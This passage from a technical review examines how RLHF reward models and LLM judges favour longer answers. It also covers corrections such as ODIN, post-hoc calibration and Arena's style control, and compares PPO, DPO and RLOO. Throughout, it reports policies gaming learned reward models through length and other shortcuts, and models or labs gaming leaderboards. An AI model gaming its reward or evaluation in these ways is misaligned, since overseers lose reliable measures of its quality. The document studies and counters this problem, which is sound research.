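| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

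With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the learned reward and the length reward are indistinguishable on all three datasets. A win rate over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has captured human preferences, since a reward that only counts tokens did equally well.

But the result doesn't show that the judges were rewarding length alone. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length reward wrote answers only 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's. It won almost as often as ordinary PPO, whose answers were about twice as long. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers than this policy, but they won slightly less than half the time, so training on the length reward must have changed something besides length.

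Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. A policy can reach a length target by repeating itself, but the KL penalty discourages repetitive text because such text is unlikely under the SFT model. The policy may have had to write more descriptive answers instead. The RLCD results fit this explanation, because without the penalty the answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%.

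The SFT models may also have been easy to beat. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between their supervised model and reinforcement learning just by tuning the supervised model's sampling temperature and number of training passes. Singhal and colleagues used publicly available SFT models and sampling settings based on a library's defaults. If those models had similar room for improvement, a crude reward may have been enough to beat them.

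This test also compared the two kinds of PPO policy only with the SFT model. Two policies can beat a weak model equally often and still differ when a judge compares them directly, so the learned reward may have had benefits that these win rates do not show.

### Attempts to shorten the answers

If length is only a side effect of PPO, it should be possible to stop the growth and keep the improvement. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the reinforcement learning stage:

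- **Stronger KL penalty:** the coefficient of 0.12 described above.
- **Reward normalisation:** rescaling the rewards with running averages, much as Fudan's PPO-max does.
- **Omitting long answers:** replacing answers above a length threshold with others from the same batch, so that PPO never reinforces them.
- **Length penalty:** adding (1 − len(y)/N)σ to the reward, where N is roughly the SFT model's average length and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. With N at 100, a 150-token answer loses half a standard deviation.

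The next table gives average lengths, with win rates against ordinary PPO in brackets. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward normalisation | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Omitting long answers | 127 (48%) | Failed | Failed |
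| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 (44%) |

Every run that worked still produced longer answers than the SFT model, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues took the failed runs as further evidence that PPO depended on length to raise the reward.

The WebGPT results also support a more hopeful reading, because reward normalisation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 while barely lowering the win rate, so the judges placed little value on the last hundred tokens. On RLCD, the same change lowered the win rate by 9 percentage points. Normalising also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, so it may work partly by making the penalty stronger or weaker.

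Changing the reward model's training data had larger effects. The team tried three versions:

- **Balancing:** they removed pairs until preferred answers were longer as often as they were shorter, by similar amounts. If 300 preferred answers are about 20 tokens longer than the rejected ones and 200 are about 20 tokens shorter, balancing drops 100 of the first group.
- **Removing easy pairs:** they trained only on pairs that an earlier reward model had not separated confidently, about half the data.
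- **Adding mismatched answers:** they added pairs in which an answer to the right question, even one that people had rejected, beats a good answer to a different question.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, followed by the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
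| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Easy pairs removed | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, but the reward model was then barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, even though length no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

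On Stack, the policy trained with balancing wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for ordinary PPO. The judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is the best evidence in the paper that PPO can improve answers without lengthening them.

The balanced Stack reward model was also 8 percentage points less accurate than the original. The held-out comparisons are probably skewed towards long answers, like the training data, so a model that ignores length loses accuracy on them. The less accurate model still produced the better policy, so accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality, as in Fudan's tests.

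Adding mismatched answers beat ordinary PPO only on Stack, where it won 58% of comparisons but left the answers at 256 tokens. None of the changes helped on all three datasets.

### Where reward models get the preference

The original comparisons slightly favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues measured how often always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference. OpenAI had published the same kind of figure for its Reddit summaries, using pairs written by a single model.

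| Comparisons | Picking the longer answer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised model's summaries | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Reddit, RLHF policy's summaries | 55.8% | 62.3% |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% |

All the reward models did better than the length rule, so they had learned something besides length, but the margin on WebGPT was only about 6 points. OpenAI's WebGPT labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which suggests that a better reward model was possible.

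To find out why a small bias in the data produced such a strong correlation, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual answer pairs through five passes of reward model training. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the difference over the last four passes. Most averages were close to zero, meaning that the reward model barely separated the two answers.

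They then grouped the pairs by this average and applied the length rule to each group. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the reward model was confident and right, and the shorter one when it was confident and wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where PPO's gains also depended most on length. A likely explanation is that most comparisons are hard to learn from, so the minority in which the length rule is right has a disproportionate influence.

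Wang and colleagues at Fudan used almost the same score difference to search for wrong labels, so this finding complicates their results. If their reward models also relied on length, annotators may have been right to choose the shorter answer in some of the suspect cases. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the suspect labels, so reliance on length probably doesn't explain all of them, though GPT-4 may also prefer longer answers.

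Whether PPO lengthens answers also depends on the kind of preference the reward model is trained on. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores were negatively correlated with length, at about −0.3. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen the answers, probably because refusals are short and usually harmless. The answers eventually began to look strange, so the policy may have found other shortcuts. This suggests that the reward model was the main cause of the longer answers in these experiments, although length can also grow for other reasons, such as the way GRPO's loss handles long answers.

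DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than PPO's, but they suggest that the problem is not specific to PPO. It may not be specific to 7-billion-parameter reward models either, since reward models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate. The team didn't train policies with the larger models, so their effect on length is unknown.

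### Comparing answers of the same length

Huang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about PPO. Their policies also wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, so they compared win rates among summaries of similar length relative to the human-written reference. GPT-3.5 preferred the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy's summaries to the references more often than it preferred the SFT model's summaries to the references, at every relative length. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same pattern with human labelers in 2020.

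These results don't contradict the 2% figure for WebGPT, because the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues counted how often a separate judge preferred a summary. Singhal and colleagues measured changes in the score of the reward model that the policy had trained against, and they did not report win rates for answers of equal length. A judge could find a policy's answers noticeably better even if its reward at a given length barely changed.

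The studies also differ in ways that would make length more important in one than in the other.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Singhal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reddit summaries | Questions and conversation | Reddit summaries |
| Length limit for final answers | 48 tokens | 256 tokens | 53 tokens |
| Largest policy, in parameters | 6.7 billion | 7 billion | 6.9 billion |
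| Answers generated in PPO | 1 million | About 10,000 to 13,000 | 1 million |
| Judge | People | 12 simulated annotators | GPT-3.5 |

The task is the most convincing explanation. Summaries limited to 48 or 53 tokens can't more than double in length the way the WebGPT answers did. Preferred summaries in the Reddit comparisons are also only slightly longer than rejected ones, with medians of 32 and 30 tokens. The Stack results fit this explanation, since the share of the reward gain not due to length was largest where answers had the least room to grow.

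Model size explains little, because the largest policies in all three studies are about the same size. It may still matter for much larger models, which none of the studies tested.

LoRA and the short training runs might have mattered more. A policy can easily learn to write longer answers, but subtler improvements may need more training or more adjustable weights. Singhal and colleagues tried runs of up to 400 steps and generally saw no further improvement, but even those runs used fewer than 26,000 answers. They did not repeat the experiments with all the weights adjustable. LoRA can't be the only cause of length growth, since OpenAI's 2020 policies, which were trained before LoRA existed, also wrote longer summaries.

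Judge bias matters less when the answers have the same length. If GPT-3.5 is biased toward long summaries, it should favour a long SFT summary and a long PPO summary about equally. The bias matters more for overall win rates, where Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the longer summaries were really better.

Grouping answers by length doesn't show how good the SFT model would have been if its developers had trained it to write 45-token summaries. A summary of that length may be typical of the PPO policy but unusually rambling for the SFT model, and the two models may write 45-token summaries for different posts. OpenAI's regression has a similar problem, because it assumes length can change while everything else about the summary stays the same.

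### When a longer answer is a better one

Length can be part of quality, although all these corrections treat it as a nuisance. OpenAI's labelers found that RLHF improved the coverage of summaries more than their accuracy or coherence, and covering more of a post usually takes more words. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a Reddit user in a five-year relationship develops feelings for a friend. The smallest SFT model's summary mentions only the feelings. The PPO policy's longer summary includes the relationship, without which a reader would miss the point of the post.

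Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT labelers to consider five criteria in rough order of importance. Additional helpful information came third, even if it did not directly answer the question, and avoiding irrelevant information usually came last. A preference for longer answers in this dataset therefore partly reflects OpenAI's instructions.

The sample answers in Singhal and colleagues' paper show how mixed the effect can be. One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gives a one-sentence answer about muscle memory, while the PPO policy writes seven sentences and concludes that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Another question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrongly picks paper and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly picks iron and aluminium nails, then adds a long explanation that contains mistakes. If a reward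 model scores both longer answers highly, its high score for the second may not depend on the answer being correct.

OpenAI's human comparisons and Huang and colleagues' results make a good case that PPO can improve short summaries beyond making them longer. It is hard to infer the same about open-ended answers from a higher reward or a win rate over the SFT model, because Singhal and colleagues got similar win rates with a reward based only on token count. Their results with balanced Stack data suggest that PPO itself was not the obstacle to better answers, since it produced shorter and better-liked answers once the reward model stopped favouring length.

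## Correcting for length in reward models and leaderboards

Singhal and colleagues removed a reward model's preference for length on some datasets by balancing the training data, but the model became less accurate. Later researchers tried to correct for length more directly, either by statistically adjusting a judge's verdicts on leaderboards or by removing the effect of length from the reward before training a policy on it.

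### Who would win at equal length?

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that grew out of the AlpacaFarm project. Each model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge favored long answers, but the designers did not correct for this at first because people had shown a similar preference.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the AlpacaEval leaderboard was easy to game by changing the prompt. The baseline model scores 50% against its own ordinary answers. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

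Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice:

P(m beats b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x )

Here θ_m and θ_b are the strengths of the evaluated model m and the baseline b. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how much extra length helps model m. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, which can affect the two models differently.

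To estimate which model would win at equal length, they set the length term to zero, as OpenAI had done for its Reddit summaries in 2020. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting predictions over all the instructions. Suppose the other terms add up to −0.4, φ_m is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 40%.

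Unlike OpenAI's version, this one estimates the effect of length separately for each model, and it corrects an LLM judge instead of human labelers.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
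| Snorkel's version of Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's version of Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

Before the correction, two small open models ranked above Claude 3 Opus. *How RLHF works, part 2*, an Interconnects newsletter article published after the correction, cited models from the two companies that made them as examples of tuning for such scores.

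After the correction, AlpacaEval's rankings also agreed better with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the sample is small and a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so luck could still explain the improvement. There is clearer evidence that the correction makes the leaderboard harder to game. With the length term removed, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the prompt changed.

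The correction itself can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised its win rate from a raw 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ_m small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still about three times the raw one.

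### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Arena's voters may favour long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that a ranking is free of length bias. LMSYS, the group that ran Arena, tested for this in the site's votes in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). It used a regression with four added features: the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. A 520-token answer therefore counts as barely longer than a 500-token one (20/1,020, or 0.02), while a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one (20/60, or 0.33).

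In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore seems to come from the length of the answers that contain them.

Correcting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first, so style did not fully explain the rankings.

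LMSYS acknowledged that these votes can't completely separate style from quality. Writing out the reasoning on a hard problem makes a model's answer longer and more likely to be right. The regression may attribute part of that success to length and lower the model's score. Randomised trials that show users longer and shorter versions of the same answer would be a better test, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

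In 2025 the site, now called Arena, also began correcting for the number of emojis in an answer and for its emotional tone, as classified by another language model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 records two more biases, found in votes from a new kind of comparison. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

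The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects on its leaderboard for models that search the web, so it left style control off for that leaderboard while it studied those effects.

### ODIN: a separate score for length

Correcting a leaderboard for length doesn't change the policy, which has already learned from whatever the reward model scored highly. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first adjusted PPO to keep the policy from learning a length bias. Tighter clipping, caps on the reward and a length penalty all helped somewhat, but the settings interacted, and they found no simple rule for choosing them. They then changed the reward model instead.

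ODIN's reward model has two final layers instead of one, which produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Training and use go as follows:

1. The model learns to predict people's choices from the sum r_Q + r_L, using the usual loss.
2. A second loss, |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation within a batch, pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to ignore it. Its lowest possible value is −1.
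3. A third loss pushes the weights of the two final layers to be orthogonal, so that they draw on different parts of the model's internal representation.
4. During reinforcement learning, the program discards r_L and rewards the policy with r_Q alone.

For example, suppose people preferred the longer of two answers, which scored 1.0 higher on length and 0.2 higher on quality. The total lead of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% predicted probability that they would choose it. But the policy earns only 0.2 more reward for writing the longer answer. Without the length score, the quality score would have had to account for the whole preference.

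Chen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on public conversations that volunteers had written and ranked. In 66% of the test pairs, people had preferred the longer answer.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
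| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost vanished, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But when people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality score was still higher for the longer one more than half the time. The score probably still depended on something that tends to accompany length.

The team compared the policies' GPT-4 ratings at each average answer length. At 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN always did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs had a length penalty, reward clipping and a larger search for good settings. Eight college students also compared answers to 60 prompts in each of three length groups and preferred ODIN's policies in all three. The group of judges was small. They were also instructed to value brevity, but this probably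 made little difference because the policies in each comparison wrote answers of similar average length.

### Subtracting the trend from a finished reward model

ODIN requires training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct an existing one using only a batch of answers that it has already scored. (This is Zeyu Huang's team at Edinburgh, not the one behind the summarisation reproduction.) They treat each score as the sum of two parts:

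r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

where r* is the score they want and b is a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus at a given length from the average score of answers of about that length, and subtract it.

Suppose a 400-character answer scores 1.0 and a 1,600-character answer to the same prompt scores 1.8. If answers of around 400 characters average 0.5 and those of around 1,600 average 1.6, subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The shorter answer now ranks higher, because the longer answer's score was close to average for its length.

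The team fits a smooth curve with locally weighted regression. At each length, this method fits a straight line to the nearby points, giving more weight to closer ones and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The paper's headline result, an average gain of 3.11 points on the benchmark, comes from applying a simple length penalty before calibrating. At worst, a model lost about one point.

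The team also used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with using the original scores, by about 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character achieved most of the gain. In one of the Llama set-ups, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with calibration. Unlike the fixed penalty, calibration adapts to each reward model. A penalty that suits one reward model may be far too weak for another whose scores cover a wider range.

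These win rates are partly circular evidence, because AlpacaEval's metric removes the effect of length and so favours methods that do the same. The December 2025 paper *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* shows that the choice of metric can change which method ranks first. Its debiased reward model produced the best length-controlled win rate, but a competing method had a higher raw win rate.

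### What the corrections throw away

Calibration relies on the assumption that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, the method subtracts real quality along with the bias. ODIN has a similar weakness, because its quality score must be uncorrelated with length even if good answers in the data tend to be longer.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the downside on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. They retrained ODIN and a length-balanced reward model and added their own variant, ALBM. It keeps ODIN's two scores but has a third layer that uses the prompt to weight the length score. Length can therefore count for more in answers to a request for a detailed explanation than in answers to a narrow factual question.

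The table shows each reward model's accuracy, the average length of answers from the policy trained with it, and how often GPT-4o preferred those answers to the ordinary policy's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Policy's average length | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 81% | 36% | 261 | – |
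| Length-balanced | 59.1% | 56% | 63% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 55% | 61% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 70% | 53% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

ODIN lost 4.3 points of accuracy here, compared with 0.9 in its own paper. Length was probably more informative about quality in this dataset, since OpenAI had asked the WebGPT labelers to give credit for additional helpful information. But the drop in accuracy overstates the harm to the policy. GPT-4o chose the ODIN policy's answers almost as often as the ordinary policy's, although they were about a fifth shorter. The length-balanced policy did much worse, and its answers were shorter than even the SFT model's 198 tokens.

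ALBM's results suggest that letting the influence of length depend on the prompt works better than removing it for every prompt. However, the method's inventors produced these results themselves, using an LLM judge that may favour longer answers. Bu and colleagues also found in early experiments that some combinations of model and data showed no length exploitation, so a correction would help little in those cases.

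The disagreement is partly about what counts as bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which is how much information an answer contains. Its experiments indicate that length affects the judge's choice through information mass. If so, correcting for length partly corrects for the amount of information in an answer.

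*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target that avoids this problem. For each school mathematics question, it compares a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. Under this standard, a reward model can prefer longer answers in general, as long as length never makes it rank a wrong answer above a right one. The standard works well where answers are clearly right or wrong, but is harder to apply to advice or conversation.

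### Newer methods and other surface features

Several recent methods try to teach the reward model to distinguish length from content instead of suppressing length afterwards. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate artificial pairs of answers, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. Training on both exposes the reward model to each factor varying on its own, which rarely happens in ordinary comparisons. They report less length bias and more concise policy outputs.

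In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues train the model to predict which of two prompts a single answer fits better, instead of the usual comparison of two answers to one prompt. For instance, a 120-word answer fits a request for at most 150 words better than a request for at most 100. The model thus learns to treat length as something a user can ask for, separate from the quality of the content. The training also helps fine-tuned models follow explicit instructions about length, which they often fail to do.

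How the bias varies with length also matters. A fixed penalty per token assumes that every extra token earns the same undeserved reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues instead learn the relationship from the data, much as Zeyu Huang does by fitting a curve to a finished model.

Reward models can also be corrected for surface features other than length, though length is the easiest to measure. Zeyu Huang and colleagues applied their calibration to counts of headers, lists and bold text, without correcting for length, and gained 1.86 points on RewardBench. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and words that the answer repeats from the question.

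Jargon, vagueness and flattery are harder to count. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore has a language model rewrite answers to add or remove one such feature. To test vagueness, one rewrite touches briefly on many aspects of a topic, and another goes deeper into a single aspect at roughly the same length. If a reward model prefers the first, length can't be the reason. (Flattery is related to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.)

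All of these methods require someone to identify a feature before they can correct for it. A policy that can no longer gain reward from length may exploit another feature that the reward model overvalues, and the growing list of corrections on Arena suggests that there will usually be one. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is a broader version of the same problem.

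### Have the labs adopted these corrections?

Public evidence on length correction is much better for evaluation than for training. Scale AI, which supplied labelers for InstructGPT, now runs a leaderboard based on users' votes. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

Meta's Llama 4 shows that a lab may also tune a model to voters' tastes. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators called Meta's entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed Arena's rules. The same experimental version fell on the leaderboard when Arena corrected for emojis and tone.

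Some of the research on reward models came from companies that develop language models. NVIDIA staff co-wrote ODIN, and staff of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, co-wrote Zeyu Huang's paper. Both teams experimented on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear from their papers whether either company corrects the reward models behind its own products. The leaderboards may have changed training indirectly, since developers now gain less in the rankings from longer answers alone.

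## Comparing PPO with simpler algorithms

The early lab papers all used PPO, which is slow to run and hard to tune. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives figures of about 60 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning and 4.9 for its supervised fine-tuning. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) DPO avoids much of that computation. When its inventors tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO had 57%.

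Three outside studies in 2024 examined whether PPO's added complexity is justified, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. Cohere's study found that PPO did worse than much simpler algorithms, while the other two found that PPO did better than DPO.

### Why a fine-tuned model is an easier start

PPO's inventors tested it on games and simulated robots, where a policy usually starts from random weights and so acts almost randomly at first. Rewards vary a lot, and one bad update can ruin the policy. The value network and the clipping are meant to keep training stable under these conditions.

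Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning should have less erratic policy updates, because at each step it is in effect choosing among a few sensible continuations. Their Llama SFT model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but after the first token of an answer it gave about 60% of the probability to a single token and more than 90% to the top 16.

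They tested this idea by changing λ, the setting that controls how much PPO relies on the value network. When λ is 1, the advantage is the answer's actual reward minus the network's prediction. Lower values replace part of the actual reward with predictions for later tokens, which reduces noise but brings in the network's errors. The team tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 (the value OpenAI had used) and 1, and the policy's reward rose with each increase.

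Clipping also had little effect. It affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and training went slightly better without it. In Fudan's earlier tests, changing the clip range also made little difference.

But Ahmadian and colleagues' result depends on how many updates the program makes with each batch. They made only two, which leaves the policy little time to move away from the version that generated the answers. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO runs that reused each batch more. The share of clipped updates rose with reuse, and for most models training collapsed at eight or more passes. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO tolerated reuse better than REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping. So clipping may still be useful to developers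 who want to generate fewer answers.

### The leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE dates from 1992. Ahmadian and colleagues used a version that treats the whole answer as one action, because the reward model scores only complete answers. This version multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) by R − b, where R is the answer's reward after the KL penalty and b is a baseline, so R − b serves as the advantage.

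The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. It takes no account of how easy the prompt is. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Suppose the policy writes four answers with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
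|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.13 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.20 | −0.80 |

Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second unchanged. If the prompt were easier and every reward were 3 points higher, the advantages would be the same. PPO uses a value network to make this kind of adjustment, but here the rewards of the other answers are used instead.

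Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the estimated gradient is correct on average. Using the average of all four rewards as the baseline would give advantages of 1.0, 0, −0.4 and −0.6, each three-quarters of its leave-one-out value. With a fixed number of answers, the choice between these baselines therefore only changes the size of the update.

RLOO needs one fewer large model in memory than PPO, but it has to generate several answers to each prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this estimator on RLHF but credit its invention to a 2019 paper by Wouter Kool and colleagues.

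### Cohere's results

The team trained models of about 7 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the human-written summaries or with the preferred answers in Anthropic's data. "Stripped-down PPO" in the table sets λ to 1 and omits clipping and the probability ratio, but it still learns a baseline with a separate network.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
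|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Stripped-down PPO | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO did best on all three tasks, though increasing the number of answers from two to four lowered its score on one of them. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average gained at most 3 points, which suggests the baseline network contributed little.

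The low PPO score on Llama dialogues is harder to accept. Simplifying PPO raised its win rate by 20 points, although the team's reward curves had shown only a slight gain from removing the clipping. The PPO policy's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 was choosing the more helpful reply, and a 16-token reply is rarely very helpful. The team also tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. These results are good evidence that RLOO works, but weaker evidence of how well PPO can perform when it is well tuned.

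### Xu and colleagues' stronger PPO

Two months later, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing started from a different puzzle. ChatGPT and Claude were thought to rely on PPO, yet DPO models were ahead on many academic benchmarks. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic versions of PPO were badly set up. They began with a basic version that used batches of 64 answers and added three changes in turn:

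- **Advantage normalisation:** whitening the advantages in each batch.
- **Larger batches:** 512 answers instead of 64.
- **A moving reference model:** the model that the KL penalty uses for comparison slowly follows the policy, instead of remaining the SFT model.

They tested the resulting models on Anthropic's dialogues, with a separate reward model scoring the responses, and on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The table gives the share of problems solved within five attempts for APPS and within 1,000 for CodeContests.

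| | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

With the three changes, PPO clearly improved the model on code, where the basic version had made it worse. The changes hardly mattered on dialogue, where basic PPO already scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611. Poor settings of this kind therefore can't explain why PPO had looked weak in academic work on conversation. Doubling the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 had a much larger effect on dialogue, cutting the reward from 0.718 to 0.629.

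The code experiments also differ from ordinary RLHF because the reward came from running each program against test cases, without a reward model or human preferences. A moving reference model lets the policy drift further from where it started, which is less risky when the reward is nearly perfect than when the policy can exploit a learned one.

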